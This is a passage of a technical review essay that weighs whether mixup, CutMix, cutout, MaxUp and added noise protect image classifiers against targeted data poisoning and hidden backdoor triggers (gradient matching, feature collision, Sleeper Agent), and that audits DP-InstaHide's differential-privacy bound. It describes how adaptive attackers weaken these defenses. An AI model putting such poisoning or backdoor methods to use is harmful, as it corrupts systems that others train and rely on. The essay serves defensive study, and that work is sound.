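For Convex Polytope, standard augmentation could account for all of the protection attributed to mixing. With either optimizer, the attack succeeded less often after standard augmentation and normalization were added to pretraining than it did with mixup or CutMix. The comparison is loose because the changes affected different stages of training, but it gives no reason to think that mixing protects a network better than the augmentation most victims already use.

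Mixing probably protected against feature collision more than standard augmentation did. If the attack still succeeded 42% of the time, the lower of the two rates with standard augmentation, the chance of at most one success in 20 trials would be about 0.03%. But changing the victim's network to a ResNet-18 had alone disrupted the attack just as thoroughly.

A fairer test would use the version of feature collision that Geiping and colleagues prepared for flips and crops. For feature collision, *DP-InstaHide* reports neither adaptive success rates nor clean accuracy, so its results cannot show whether mixing would stop an attacker who had prepared for it, or how much clean accuracy would be lost.

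### Tests by other researchers

Because the two central papers overlap, neither independently confirms the other. Other researchers have tested mixing against related attacks, with mixed results.

*Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2022) used gradient matching to plant a hidden trigger, and the attack still succeeded 69.75% of the time against mixup. Liu and colleagues report 83.48% for the same attack without a defense. The difference is about 14 points, which is close to its standard error of 13 if the published margins are standard errors.

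*Vision Transformers Under Data Poisoning Attacks*, a bachelor's thesis by Peery (2023), reports a result more favorable to these defenses. Peery attacked DeiT-Ti, a small vision transformer, while fine-tuning it from public pretrained weights. Ordinary gradient matching failed on CIFAR-100 with a budget of 0.1%, a bound of 32/255 and the heavy augmentation recommended for the network, which includes mixup and CutMix. It then succeeded against all eight networks trained on CIFAR-10 with only flips and crops. But Peery had also raised the budget to 1% and changed the image size and training settings, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of mixing.

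Peery's last experiment was a closer comparison. The target was a photograph of a dog, the poison class was "frog", and the attacker could alter 50 CIFAR-10 images by up to 32/255. He picked the images to poison in three ways:

- at random, as in ordinary gradient matching
- by how strongly the attacker's objective responded to changes in each image
- by how well each image's training gradient already matched the attacker's goal

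He then trained networks with and without mixup, CutMix and label smoothing together. Label smoothing moves a little of each label's weight to the other classes. Every batch in the networks trained with these methods received either mixup or CutMix. The attacker's network used the same augmentation as the victim's, so this was a simple adaptive test.

Only the third method worked. It succeeded in all three training runs without the augmentation package and in neither of the two with it. That is encouraging, but if the augmentations had no effect, a split this clean would still occur one time in ten. All five runs also used the same dog. The package includes label smoothing, so the result does not show that mixing alone stopped the attack.

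Peery also measured the attacker's loss, which is low when the network gives the target a high probability of being a frog. The augmentations raised the average loss from 0.20 to 3.13 for the strongest attack, but lowered it from 8.65 to 4.44 for ordinary gradient matching. Label smoothing is a simpler explanation for this drop than the defense helping the attacker. Peery writes that each class received at least 0.1 of every label, which would make the labels for all ten classes identical, so he probably means the usual total of 0.1, or 0.01 per class. A network that learned those labels perfectly would give every dog a 1% probability of being a frog, so the attacker's loss would be $-\ln 0.01\approx 4.6$ even without poisoning. The success counts are therefore better evidence than the loss, which cannot be compared fairly between networks with and without the augmentations.

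Attacks with other goals can respond quite differently to these defenses. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* (2026) mainly reviews attacks that make a dataset useless for training, and describes the effect of augmentation on poisoning as unpredictable. One such attack, error-minimizing noise, makes images so easy to fit that a network learns little from them, and its inventors claimed that it withstands mixup, CutMix and cutout.

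Neither of the two central papers includes a test of Bullseye Polytope, the strongest transfer attack in the benchmark. Aghakhani and colleagues tested it against two defenses that filter out suspicious training images, and Liu and colleagues tested it against added noise. Mixup's weak result against Convex Polytope gives some reason to doubt that it would stop Bullseye Polytope, a stronger attack of the same kind.

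## Why would mixing weaken a poison?

Researchers have offered four explanations for the drop in poison success. All four could be partly right, but each leads to a different prediction that existing experiments can test at least roughly.

| Explanation | What should follow if it is the main one |
|---|---|
| Clean images dilute the poisons | Wider mixtures protect better, whether or not the attacker prepares on a network trained with mixup |
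| Mixing smooths the class regions | Other methods that smooth the network protect it too, even without mixing |
| Poison perturbations are fragile | Random noise protects at least as well as mixing |
| The victim's network differs from the attacker's | Protection disappears once the attacker trains their network as the victim does |

### Dilution by clean images

*DP-InstaHide* hypothesizes that mixing poisons with other, mostly clean images dilutes and deactivates them. Mixing with width $k$ makes each perturbation fainter but puts it in $k$ times as many examples, so the total perturbation stays the same.

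Does spreading the same total over more examples weaken it? Let $\Delta$ be a poison's perturbation and $\tilde x$ the mixture as it would look without the perturbation. If the poison has weight $\lambda$ in the mixture, the training gradient is approximately

$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\tilde x+\lambda\Delta,\tilde y;\theta)\approx\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\tilde x,\tilde y;\theta)+\lambda J\Delta$$

where the matrix $J$ describes how the gradient responds to small pixel changes. If $J$ were the same for every mixture, $k$ mixtures with weight $1/k$ would together contribute $k\cdot\frac1k J\Delta=J\Delta$, exactly as much as the unmixed poison, and dilution would achieve nothing.

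Dilution itself can therefore matter only if a perturbation's effect is not proportional to its size. If the effect grew with the square of the size, two half-strength copies would have half the effect of the original, and four quarter-strength copies would have a quarter. If it grew with the square root, two half-strength copies would have 41% more effect than the original, so mixing would help the attacker.

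Mixed labels are one reason to expect a disproportionate effect, because the attacker chose the perturbation on the assumption that the whole label would be "bird", the poison's own label. In an equal two-way mixture, both the perturbation and the poison's label have half their usual weight. Two such mixtures together contain the equivalent of one full perturbation, but the network trains on only half of it under the poison's own label. It trains on the other half under the partners' labels, most of which are not "bird". With four-way mixtures, the share under the poison's own label falls to a quarter.

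A backdoor experiment in *DP-InstaHide* shows that mixing with clean images does not always weaken a poison. When every training image of one class carried a small patch, the patch triggered misclassification 98.3% of the time without mixing and 99.8% of the time with mixup. Most patched images were mixed with unpatched images from other classes, but a patch at half strength came with a label at half weight, so the network could still learn that the patch indicated the class. When only 10% of the class was patched, mixup lowered the success rate from 45.6% to 23.9%, perhaps because the network could also learn the class from its unpatched images. Targeted poisons use faint perturbations, which are much harder to learn than a visible patch, so these results are only loosely comparable.

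Two results for gradient matching count against dilution as the main explanation. In Borgnia and colleagues' experiments, the adaptive attacker trained a network with the victim's augmentation but did not mix the poisons while optimizing them. The victim diluted these poisons just as much as ordinary ones, yet the attack's success rate against four-way mixup rose from 5% to 55%. The most effective defense against the adaptive attacker was MaxUp with cutouts, which never combines a poison with a clean image.

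### Smoother class regions

Borgnia and colleagues argue that targeted attacks "gerrymander" the boundary between classes, leaving the target in a small, irregular region assigned to the poison class. Mixup trains the network to change its prediction gradually along the straight line between two images, and they expect this to remove such regions.

Later theory partly supports the idea that mixup smooths a network. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?*, approximated the mixup loss for two classes as the ordinary loss plus three extra terms. The most relevant one is

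$$\mathcal R_2=\frac{\mathbb E[(1-\lambda)^2]}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}h''(f(x_i))\;\nabla f(x_i)^{\top}\,\mathbb E_r\big[(r-x_i)(r-x_i)^{\top}\big]\,\nabla f(x_i)$$

Here $f$ is the network's output, $\nabla f(x_i)$ is its slope with respect to the pixels of training image $x_i$, and $r$ is a randomly chosen training image. The factor $h''$ is largest where the network is least certain. The term is large when the output changes steeply from one training image toward others, so minimizing the mixup loss discourages steep slopes in those directions. Another of the three terms involves the output's curvature. *On Mixup Regularization* (2020) derives a similar effect by treating mixup as ordinary training with random perturbations.

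The size of this penalty depends on the mixing weights. In the formula, $\lambda$ follows an adjusted Beta distribution that favors $x_i$ over its partner. With $\alpha=1$, the usual CIFAR-10 setting, the average of $(1-\lambda)^2$ is 1/6. With $\alpha=0.2$, a common ImageNet setting, it is 1/14, so the penalty is less than half as strong.

Zhang, Deng and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, a low mixup loss limits how much small changes to an image can raise the loss. The range of changes covered by this guarantee can be tiny. In their experiment with 100 artificial data points, a quantity that helps determine this range reached 0.061 after training, which with $\alpha=1$ would cover changes of about 2% of the inputs' typical size. More importantly, the theorem covers attackers who alter the image they want misclassified, not those who alter the training data.

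Mixup's penalty may do little to flatten the slopes that the attacker uses. It acts on slopes at the training images, which do not include the target, and mainly in the directions in which those images differ from each other. Photographs differ mostly in broad patterns of light and color, whereas a poison's perturbation is closer to fine noise.

Mixup does not always remove small regions. In *Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-Style Training*, Chidambaram, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested it on three points on a line, at 0, 1 and 2, with the middle point in a different class from the other two. With $\alpha=1$, a small network trained with mixup still classified the middle point correctly and gave the wrong class a probability of only 16%. With $\alpha=32$, which keeps the mixing weights close to one half, that probability rose to 60%, and the network misclassified the point.

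Mixup can override the label of a training point that lies on a line between two others, at least one of which has a different label, because mixtures of the outer two can land on top of it. Chidambaram and colleagues proved that the best possible mixup classifier fits every training point when no point lies in such a position. Real images rarely do. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 networks trained with mixup classified the original training images with accuracy within 1 percentage point of ordinarily trained networks, even with nearly equal mixing weights.

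So mixup does not generally stop a network from fitting individual images. But a difference of 1 percentage point is 500 images, as many as the poison budget. The training set contained no poisons, so the experiment cannot show whether mixup-trained networks fit them.

Gradient matching may also work without creating a small region around the target. In *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, Geiping and colleagues plotted the features of a successfully attacked network in two dimensions. The poisons clustered opposite the target instead of around it, and the boundary had shifted so that the target fell in the poison class.

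The best evidence for smoothing comes from MaxUp. Gong and colleagues had argued that MaxUp implicitly penalizes steep slopes, and Borgnia and colleagues take its strong result against poisons as support for that view. The result fits the prediction that smoothing protects a network even without mixing. However, Borgnia and colleagues did not measure how smooth their networks were near the targets, and MaxUp lowered accuracy the most.

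### Fragile perturbations

Liu and colleagues took individual training images and plotted how well a gradient-matching poison's gradient matched the attacker's goal as they moved the perturbation slightly in two random directions. Some images had regions where the match was good, and others had none within the perturbation bound, so an attacker can make effective poisons from only some images.

They also found that effective poisons create sharp peaks in the training loss. The attacker must change an image's gradient a great deal by changing its pixels only slightly, which is possible only where the network responds very unevenly. The network then lowers the high loss by learning the perturbation, which makes the attack succeed. A small shift can move a poison out of this sharp region, so that its gradient no longer points where the attacker wants.

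An ablation supports this account. Liu and colleagues added fresh random noise to every training image at each step, at a scale of 32/255, twice the attacker's bound.

| Random noise | Poison success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 93.50% |
| Uniform | 0% | 91.61% |
| Gaussian | 0% | 89.46% |
| Bernoulli (each value shifted up or down by the same amount) | 5% | 89.31% |

Adding noise doesn't mix in a clean image or change the labels, so the attack can fail without dilution or mixed labels. The size of the pixel change doesn't seem to be the only thing that matters either. Mixing a bird with a ship can easily change a pixel value by 50, much more than this noise usually does, but two-way mixup stopped the attack less thoroughly, and nearly half of the unprepared attacks succeeded against it.

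The kind of change probably matters too. Noise shifts each pixel independently, which disrupts fine patterns like the attacker's perturbation, while mixing adds the broad shapes of another photograph and leaves the perturbation fainter but recognizable. If the victim used random mixing weights, some poisons would also have reached the network almost intact.

Some attacks are less fragile than others. When Geiping and colleagues added Bernoulli noise of 16/255 in the transfer setting, Bullseye Polytope still succeeded in 18 of 20 trials, compared with all 20 without noise. The noise was half as strong as in the ablation, but the attack's design may also have helped, because only the average of the 500 poisons' features has to match the target, and independent noise largely cancels out in an average.

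A poison's fragility could protect a network even against an attacker who expects the noise. Liu and colleagues tested this with the Sleeper Agent backdoor attack against a defense that combined random noise with noise optimized for each image. When the attacker simulated random noise while making the poisons, the success rate rose from 22% to 31%, well within the margin of error and far below the 83% reached without a defense. Mixup's protection held up much less well against adaptive attackers, although they prepared differently from the attacker in this test.

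### A mismatch with the attacker's network

Geiping and colleagues expected most changes in training to defeat an unprepared attacker, who would compute the wrong perturbations because their network was trained differently from the victim's. An attacker who retrains the network exactly as the victim does can estimate the target's gradient or features more accurately.

The adaptive results of Borgnia and colleagues fit this explanation well for most of the augmentations. When the attacker used a matching network, two-way mixup, four-way mixup and cutout lost roughly 60–70% of their apparent protection, although only the change for four-way mixup is clearly larger than chance would explain. MaxUp lost less than a fifth of its apparent protection.

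A mismatch cannot explain all of the protection, because the prepared attacker still succeeded much less often against four-way mixup and MaxUp than against the control. Dilution, smoothing or fragility could account for the rest.

The remainder could also shrink if the attackers simulated mixing while making the poisons, as attackers do with flips and crops when they expect them. These attackers did not. But when Geiping and colleagues simulated their own defense while optimizing the poisons, the attack became weaker because the optimization became too difficult.

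The explanations also overlap. A network trained with mixup is probably smoother than an ordinary one, so an attacker who crafts poisons on it may find perturbations that depend less on sharp local features and survive mixing better. This would reduce both the mismatch and the poisons' fragility, and the adaptive results don't distinguish between the two effects. Neither Borgnia and colleagues nor *DP-InstaHide* reports a control in which the victim changed only a setting such as the learning rate. Without one, it is unclear how much more protection mixup gives against an unprepared attacker than any other unexpected change would.

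### Mixup and cutout as training against simulated poisons

Geiping and colleagues connect these augmentations to their own defense, which trains a network on poisons made during training. For each batch, their program

1. splits the images at random into stand-in poisons and stand-in targets;
2. alters the stand-in poisons so that training on them would push the targets toward a wrong label;
3. trains the network on both groups with their original labels.

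Suppose the simulated attack is a watermark. With opacity $\varepsilon$, a stand-in poison $x_p$ and a stand-in target $x_t$ become

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,x_p+\varepsilon\,x_t$$

which is mixup's formula with a weight of $1-\varepsilon$. If the simulated attack instead covers part of the image with a plain gray patch, the result is cutout. If the patch comes from another image and the program adjusts the label to match, the result is CutMix. In this sense, all three augmentations are special cases of training against simulated poisons.

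The watermarking in step 3 combines pixels exactly as mixup does, but a watermarked bird keeps the label "bird", while mixup gives part of the label's weight to the other image's class.

If the argument is right, each augmentation should work best against the attack it imitates. The backdoor results fit this prediction. In *DP-InstaHide*, when every image of a class carried a patch, mixup did not help, but CutMix reduced the attack's success from 98.3% to 14.1%. Geiping and colleagues tested a random-noise patch and a small logo as triggers. Training with random-noise patches reduced the noise trigger's success from 70% to 30%, but it reduced the logo's success only from 80% to 66%. Training with patches from other images, as in CutMix, reduced both to about 26%.

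Feature collision often relies on a watermark, so the argument could also explain why mixup worked well against that attack, although CutMix worked equally well. The argument gives little reason to expect either augmentation to stop gradient matching, whose perturbations don't look like a second photograph or a patch.

### Why did CutMix behave differently?

CutMix did worse than two-way mixup against gradient matching that wasn't adapted to the defense, but appeared to do better against the adaptive attack. Borgnia and colleagues attribute this reversal to the unpredictable position of the CutMix patch. They add that mixup leaves the whole perturbation in the image, where an attacker who anticipates the defense can rely on it.

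The Cutout results count against this explanation. An attacker cannot predict the position of Cutout's box either, yet the adaptive attack succeeded against it 81% of the time, more often than against mixup. An attacker may also be able to handle unpredictable positions by simulating them, as gradient matching does with random crops. The adaptive attacker did not simulate CutMix's boxes while making the poisons, so the experiment did not test whether the boxes' unpredictable positions are an obstacle.

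Theory does not settle the question. Park, Yun and Chun (2022), in *A Unified Analysis of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation*, extended the mixup approximation to any mask $M$. The strength of the penalty on the slopes at pixels $j$ and $k$ depends on

$$a_{jk}=\mathbb E\big[(1-M_j)(1-M_k)\big]$$

For mixup with equal weights, this is 0.25 for every pair of pixels. For CutMix with the same average share, it is about 0.5 when $j$ and $k$ are the same pixel and falls as they move apart, because a box is less likely to cover two distant pixels. CutMix therefore puts more of its penalty on nearby pixels, and Park and colleagues observed the corresponding difference in trained networks. In the measured rates, however, mixup is the better defense against unprepared attacks, even though a poison's perturbation varies from pixel to pixel, which might be expected to favor CutMix there too.

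CutMix may also leave too much of each poison intact. *Towards Understanding Why Data Augmentation Improves Generalization* (2025) models CutMix as removing some of an image's features while mixing in others. The features that remain still carry the full-strength perturbation, which may be enough for the attack.

There is too little data to choose between these accounts. If CutMix and mixup were equally effective against the adaptive attack, chance would produce a gap at least as unlikely as the observed one about 70% of the time. The reversal as a whole is more suggestive. Preparation raised success by 28 points against mixup and lowered it by 15 against CutMix, a difference of 43 points with a standard error of about 23. But a reader could pick out many such comparisons after seeing the results. An experimenter would need about 200 trials with each augmentation to have an 80% chance of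 detecting a true difference between 73% and 60%.

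## Does mixing with added noise give a provable guarantee?

Mixing with added noise can give a provable guarantee in principle, but not a useful one at the noise levels tested against these poisons. *DP-InstaHide* proposes adding random noise to mixed images and proves a limit on how often poisoning can succeed, whatever method the attacker uses, including methods not yet invented. At the noise levels that worked in the experiments, however, that limit is practically 100%.

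### Differential privacy as a limit on poisoners

The theorem concerns differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can affect the output of a computation. Large technology companies and the Census Bureau already use it, according to NIST, the US standards agency. It requires randomness. If the training procedure includes random noise, the same dataset can lead to many different networks, some more probable than others, and changing one image shifts those probabilities. Write $\mathcal M(D)$ for the random result of training on dataset $D$. The procedure is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if

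$$\Pr[\mathcal M(D)\in U]\ \le\ e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal M(D')\in U]$$

for all datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one example and for every set $U$ of possible results. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, changing one image can make an outcome at most 10.5% more probable. With $\varepsilon=10$, it can make an outcome 22,000 times more probable. A weaker version of the definition adds a small constant $\delta$ to the right-hand side.

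The limit protects privacy because someone who sees the trained network can hardly tell whether a particular photograph was in the training set. Goldblum and colleagues explain that it also restricts a poisoner, because the network cannot depend much on any one poisoned example.

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019) turned this idea into a bound in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*. Their attacker knows the whole training set and the training procedure, but not the random noise that the victim will draw, and may change, add or delete up to $l$ examples. Let $J(D)$ be the attacker's average cost when the victim trains on $D$, where the cost is never negative and a lower cost means a more successful attack. For any poisoned dataset $D'$,

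$$J(D')\ \ge\ e^{-l\varepsilon}J(D)$$

In the proof, changing one example can shrink the average cost by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, so changing $l$ examples one at a time can shrink it by a factor of at most $e^{l\varepsilon}$.

For the plane that an attacker wants labeled "bird", let the cost be 0 if the network calls it a bird and 1 otherwise. The average cost is then the attack's failure rate. If networks trained on clean data make this mistake with probability $s_0$, the poison success rate $s$ satisfies

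$$s\ \le\ 1-e^{-l\varepsilon}(1-s_0)\qquad\text{and}\qquad s\ \le\ e^{l\varepsilon}s_0$$

Applying the same argument to the attack's successes gives the second inequality. *DP-InstaHide* misprints the corresponding formula with a minus sign in the exponent, which would mean that poisoning always makes the attack less likely to succeed. The table shows the ceilings from the second inequality for $s_0=1\%$.

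| $\varepsilon$ | Highest possible success, 1 poison | Highest possible success, 500 poisons |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.0078 | 1.0% | 49% |
| 0.1 | 1.1% | Practically 100% |
| 1 | 2.7% | Practically 100% |
| 10 | Practically 100% | Practically 100% |

An $\varepsilon$ of 1 gives a fairly strong guarantee for one person's privacy but a useless one against 500 poisons. To limit the attack's success rate to one half, the defender needs an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.0078. The required value is so small partly because the bound also covers attackers who replace images and labels outright, whereas a clean-label attacker can only make small changes to pixels.

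Real attacks may do much less than the bound allows. Ma and colleagues attacked simple private models, including one that predicted the quality of 1,598 red wines with $\varepsilon=1$. By changing the data for 100 of the wines, they pushed the model toward rating a poor wine highly. Their attacks never reached the bound, either because it does not account for how a particular model learns or because better attacks exist.

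### From InstaHide to DP-InstaHide

InstaHide was a 2020 method for training on private images without revealing them. It mixed two private images with several public ones, using random weights, and then flipped the signs of the pixel values at random. It had no formal guarantee, and Carlini, Deng and colleagues (2020) broke it in *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?*

The attackers undid the sign flips by taking absolute values. They then trained a network to recognize which mixtures shared a private image, grouped the mixtures accordingly and solved for the originals. InstaHide's inventors had published a challenge with 5,000 mixtures made from 100 private images, and the attack recovered close copies of all 100 in under an hour. Mixing in more public images made the attack easier, because their sum behaved more like random noise, which averages out.

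*DP-InstaHide* replaces the sign flips with added noise. Its procedure

1. draws $k$ different images at random from the training set;
2. averages them pixel by pixel, with equal weights;
3. adds independent Laplace noise of scale $\sigma$ to every pixel value;
4. repeats this until it has $T$ noisy mixtures, on which the victim trains.

The probability density of Laplace noise with average magnitude $\sigma$ changes by a factor of at most $e$ over a distance of $\sigma$, which makes the noise convenient for proving differential privacy. If the noisy mixtures are differentially private, so is any network trained only on them.

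### The theorem and its proof

Suppose that no two images are more than 1 apart when one adds up the absolute differences between their pixel values (the L1 distance). Theorem 2 of *DP-InstaHide* then gives

$$\varepsilon=T\max\{A,B\}\le\frac{T}{k\sigma},\qquad A=\log\Big(1-\frac kn+\frac kn e^{1/(k\sigma)}\Big),\qquad B=-\log\Big(1-\frac kn+\frac kn e^{-1/(k\sigma)}\Big)$$

where $n$ is the number of training images. $A$ is always at least as large as $B$, so $\varepsilon$ equals $TA$.

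The proof compares the dataset $D$ with $D'$, which is $D$ without one image, $x_0$. Let $p(z)$ be the probability density of getting the noisy mixture $z$ from $D$, and $q(z)$ the density of getting it from $D'$.

With probability $1-k/n$, the mixture from $D$ does not include $x_0$. It is then a random mixture of images from $D'$, so this case contributes exactly $(1-k/n)\,q(z)$ to $p(z)$.

With probability $k/n$, the mixture does include $x_0$. Replacing $x_0$ with an image from $D'$ would move the average by at most $1/k$, because each image has a weight of $1/k$ and no two images are more than 1 apart. The Laplace density therefore changes by a factor of at most $e^{1/(k\sigma)}$, and this case contributes at most $(k/n)\,e^{1/(k\sigma)}q(z)$. Adding the two cases gives

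$$\frac{p(z)}{q(z)}\ \le\ 1-\frac kn+\frac kn e^{1/(k\sigma)}$$

The logarithm of the right-hand side is $A$, and the same argument in the other direction gives $B$. The procedure draws the $T$ mixtures independently, so their density ratios multiply and the logarithms add up to $TA$.

For example, with 10 images, two-way mixing and $\sigma=1$, one mixture has $A=\log(0.8+0.2e^{0.5})\approx0.12$. The simpler bound $1/(k\sigma)$ gives 0.5 because it doesn't account for the 80% chance that the mixture excludes $x_0$.

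The proof is sound, but it doesn't cover the full defense. It compares a dataset with and without an image, while a poisoner replaces an image, which can double $\varepsilon$. It also leaves out the mixed labels, to which the procedure adds no noise, though this matters less for clean-label poisons. The proof also requires equal mixing weights. Li, Cao and Yao (2022) point out in *NeuroMixGDP* that with random weights one image can make up almost the whole mixture, so removing it can move the average by nearly 1 instead of $1/k$.

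### The guarantee at the tested noise level

The most successful experiment used Laplace noise with a scale of 16/255. An image has 3,072 pixel values between 0 and 1, so two images can be as much as 3,072 apart. To meet the theorem's condition, one has to divide both the images and the noise by 3,072:

$$\sigma=\frac{16/255}{3072}\approx0.00002$$

For four-way mixing with $n=T=50{,}000$, the simpler bound is

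$$\frac{T}{k\sigma}=50{,}000\times12{,}240=612\text{ million}$$

The exact expression gives an $\varepsilon$ of 611.5 million. At that value, the bound of Ma and colleagues allows even a single poison a success rate indistinguishable from 100%. A victim who makes fresh mixtures in each of 40 epochs uses two million in total, which raises $\varepsilon$ to about 24 billion.

*DP-InstaHide* probably used a different scale. In the workshop version, the $\varepsilon$ axis of the graph runs from about 5 to 5 million, which fits if 16/255 itself was used as $\sigma$, without the division by 3,072. Four-way mixing would then have an $\varepsilon$ of about 211, which is nearly three million times too small. Even an $\varepsilon$ of 211 would give no useful limit on the effect of 500 poisons.

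A more generous calculation doesn't give a useful guarantee either. Under the attacker's perturbation bound of 16/255, a poison differed from the original image by at most 193, not 3,072. If the victim also shuffles the images so that each one enters exactly four mixtures per epoch, a poison can move each of its mixtures by a quarter of 193. Its total $\varepsilon$ for one epoch is then $193/(16/255)$, or about 3,072. For 500 poisons, the exponent $l\varepsilon$ in the bound is still about 1.5 million.

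The theorem requires a $\sigma$ of about 128 to bring $\varepsilon$ down to 0.0078, which is 128 times the greatest possible distance between two images. In the original units, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, the noise on each pixel would have a scale of about 393,000. Even after averaging all 50,000 noisy images, the remaining noise would be about 2,500 times the pixel range, so no network could learn to recognize birds from such data.

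### Does mixing $k$ images make the guarantee $k$ times stronger?

*DP-InstaHide* claims that mixing strengthens the guarantee by a factor of at least $k$ over a classical method that adds Laplace noise to every image once, without mixing, and has $\varepsilon=1/\sigma$. The claim relies on the simpler bound, $T/(k\sigma)$, which is inversely proportional to $k$. But for a full-sized dataset of $T=n$ mixtures, that bound is $n/\sigma$ at $k=1$, which for $n=50{,}000$ is 50,000 times weaker than the classical guarantee.

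The exact expression also never beats the classical method. Because the logarithm is a concave function,

$$A=\log\Big(1-\frac kn+\frac kn e^{1/(k\sigma)}\Big)\ \ge\ \frac kn\cdot\frac{1}{k\sigma}=\frac{1}{n\sigma}$$

so with $T=n$ the theorem's $\varepsilon$ is at least $1/\sigma$ for every mixture width. The table gives exact values for 50,000 images and 50,000 mixtures.

| $\sigma$ | Classical method | $k=1$ | $k=2$ | $k=4$ | $k=8$ |
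|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 (16/255 per pixel) | 48,960 | 2.4 billion | 1.2 billion | 612 million | 306 million |
| 1 | 1 | 1.72 | 1.30 | 1.14 | 1.07 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.105 | 0.103 | 0.101 | 0.101 |
| 128 | 0.0078 | 0.0078 | 0.0078 | 0.0078 | 0.0078 |

Four-way mixing divides $\varepsilon$ by four when there is little noise, but every value in that row is far too large to be useful. The improvement is about 4% at $\sigma=10$ and about 0.3% at $\sigma=128$, where the bound begins to limit what 500 poisons can do. Each image has less weight but enters more mixtures, and these effects cancel in this calculation. The $k=1$ column is worse than the classical method because random draws can pick the same image many times, and this form of differential privacy has to cover that case, however unlikely.

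Other ways of measuring privacy give mixing more credit. Li and colleagues add Gaussian noise and measure privacy by a number $\mu$. Detecting whether an image was in the dataset must be at least as hard as telling a standard bell curve from one shifted by $\mu$. Let $C$ be the greatest length of an image, meaning the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. Leaving out the labels, their approximation for large datasets requires noise with a standard deviation of

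$$\frac{C}{k\sqrt{\ln\!\big(1+\mu^2n^2/(k^2T)\big)}}$$

on each pixel. For one person's privacy at $\mu=1$, again with $n=T=50{,}000$, four-way mixing reduces the required noise from $0.30C$ to $0.09C$, a real improvement. Limiting 500 poisons to a success rate of about one half requires a $\mu$ of roughly 0.0047, and mixing then reduces the noise only from $1.16C$ to $0.97C$. For CIFAR-10 images, that is still about 54 times the full pixel range. Mixing can therefore help to protect individuals while adding little protection against a large group of poisons.

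### What a real guarantee costs in accuracy

Researchers have found that accuracy on raw photographs drops sharply when they add enough noise to meet a chosen guarantee. In *DP-CDA*, Saha, Tonoy and Imtiaz (2024) averaged CIFAR-10 images from the same class, added Gaussian noise and trained a small network on the result. Accuracy was 72% without mixing or noise and 62% with four-way mixing alone. With enough noise for an $\varepsilon$ of 10 or 20, it fell to 23%, though mixing four images still worked better than mixing any other number they tried.

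Li and colleagues measured similar losses for an earlier mixing method, which reached 24% accuracy at $\varepsilon=1$ and 33% at $\varepsilon=8$. Mixing features from a pretrained network instead of pixels raised accuracy to 90% at $\varepsilon=1$. A victim in the transfer setting could use this approach if the attacker had not poisoned the pretrained network. Ignoring the small $\delta$ in this guarantee, the bound of Ma and colleagues implies that three poisons could raise a 1% mistake rate to at most 20% at $\varepsilon=1$. With five poisons, the limit rises to 99%.

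### What the experiments with noise found

*DP-InstaHide* also tested noise scales from 2/255 to 32/255 against an improved adaptive version of gradient matching, using the same CIFAR-10 setup as the experiments without noise. MaxUp with cutouts and noise of 16/255 worked best, stopping the attack completely.

The paper reports this combination's accuracy only in a graph, whose error axis runs from about 10% to 30%. MaxUp without noise already misclassified 14% of test images, so the combination's accuracy was probably between 70% and 86%, compared with 92% for the control network.

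The number of trials is also unclear. If there were 20, as in most of the paper's other experiments, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to 17%. An adaptive attacker succeeded 20% of the time against MaxUp without noise. If noise made no difference, a gap of at least 20 percentage points would still occur by chance about 11% of the time. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the combination works against this attack, but weaker evidence that adding noise improved on MaxUp alone.

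Theorem 2 cannot explain this result, because MaxUp with cutouts doesn't average images. The theorem does cover mixup with noise, but that method apparently never stopped the attack completely. The graph of its results includes widths up to eight and noise up to 32/255, and the lowest success rate marked on the axis is 20%.

*DP-InstaHide* reports that the theory predicts the success of mixup with noise "surprisingly well". Both the calculated $\varepsilon$ and the measured success rate of the attack fall as the noise or the mixture width increases, but almost any explanation of the defense would predict this trend. The theorem's upper bound on the success rate is practically 100%, so it doesn't predict any particular rate below that. Four-way mixup without noise also made the attack fail more often, although the theorem gives no guarantee in that case.

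Noise can disrupt an attack without providing a guarantee, as a rough calculation shows. In an equal four-way mixture, a perturbation of 16/255 shrinks to 4/255, while Laplace noise with a scale of 16/255 has a standard deviation of about 23/255. The noise hides the perturbation in any single pixel. But someone who knew both the perturbation and the clean mixture could combine the evidence from all 3,072 values, and the perturbation would then stand out by almost ten standard deviations. Differential privacy has to account for that difference because some training procedure might exploit it, even though ordinary training may not.

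Defenses that add noise to the training process rather than to the images can also work without a meaningful guarantee. *SparseFed* (2021) found that noise far too weak to provide any differential privacy still reduced poisoning, though it also lowered accuracy. *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2020) notes that many poisoning attacks are much less effective when the victim limits the size of each gradient, which provides no formal privacy by itself. *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?* (2023) summarizes Jagielski and Oprea's similar suggestion that the robustness of private training may come from settings other than the noise.

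## How does mixing compare with other defenses?

Two-way mixup is among the least compute-intensive defenses against targeted poisons, but several others have stopped gradient-matching attacks more thoroughly in the papers that introduced them. Few experiments compare the defenses directly. One paper tests mixing alongside differentially private training and three filters. Most papers on newer defenses, which add noise to the images, regenerate them or remove suspicious ones, do not test mixing.

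### Differentially private training

The usual way to make training differentially private is DP-SGD, a form of gradient descent that limits how far any one image can push the weights and then hides what remains under random noise. For a batch of $B$ images with gradients $g_i$, it uses

$$g=\frac1B\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i\,\min\Big(1,\frac{C}{\|g_i\|}\Big)+\eta\Big]$$

where $C$ is the greatest length allowed for one image's gradient and $\eta$ is Gaussian noise. A poison with an unusually large gradient is cut down to the same length as everything else.

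The version tested alongside mixing was weaker. According to its appendix, *DP-InstaHide* limited only the length of the whole batch's gradient, not each image's, because ResNet-18 processes the images in a batch jointly. This shrinks every image's contribution by the same factor, so a poisoned image keeps its share of the update and only the noise can mask its effect.

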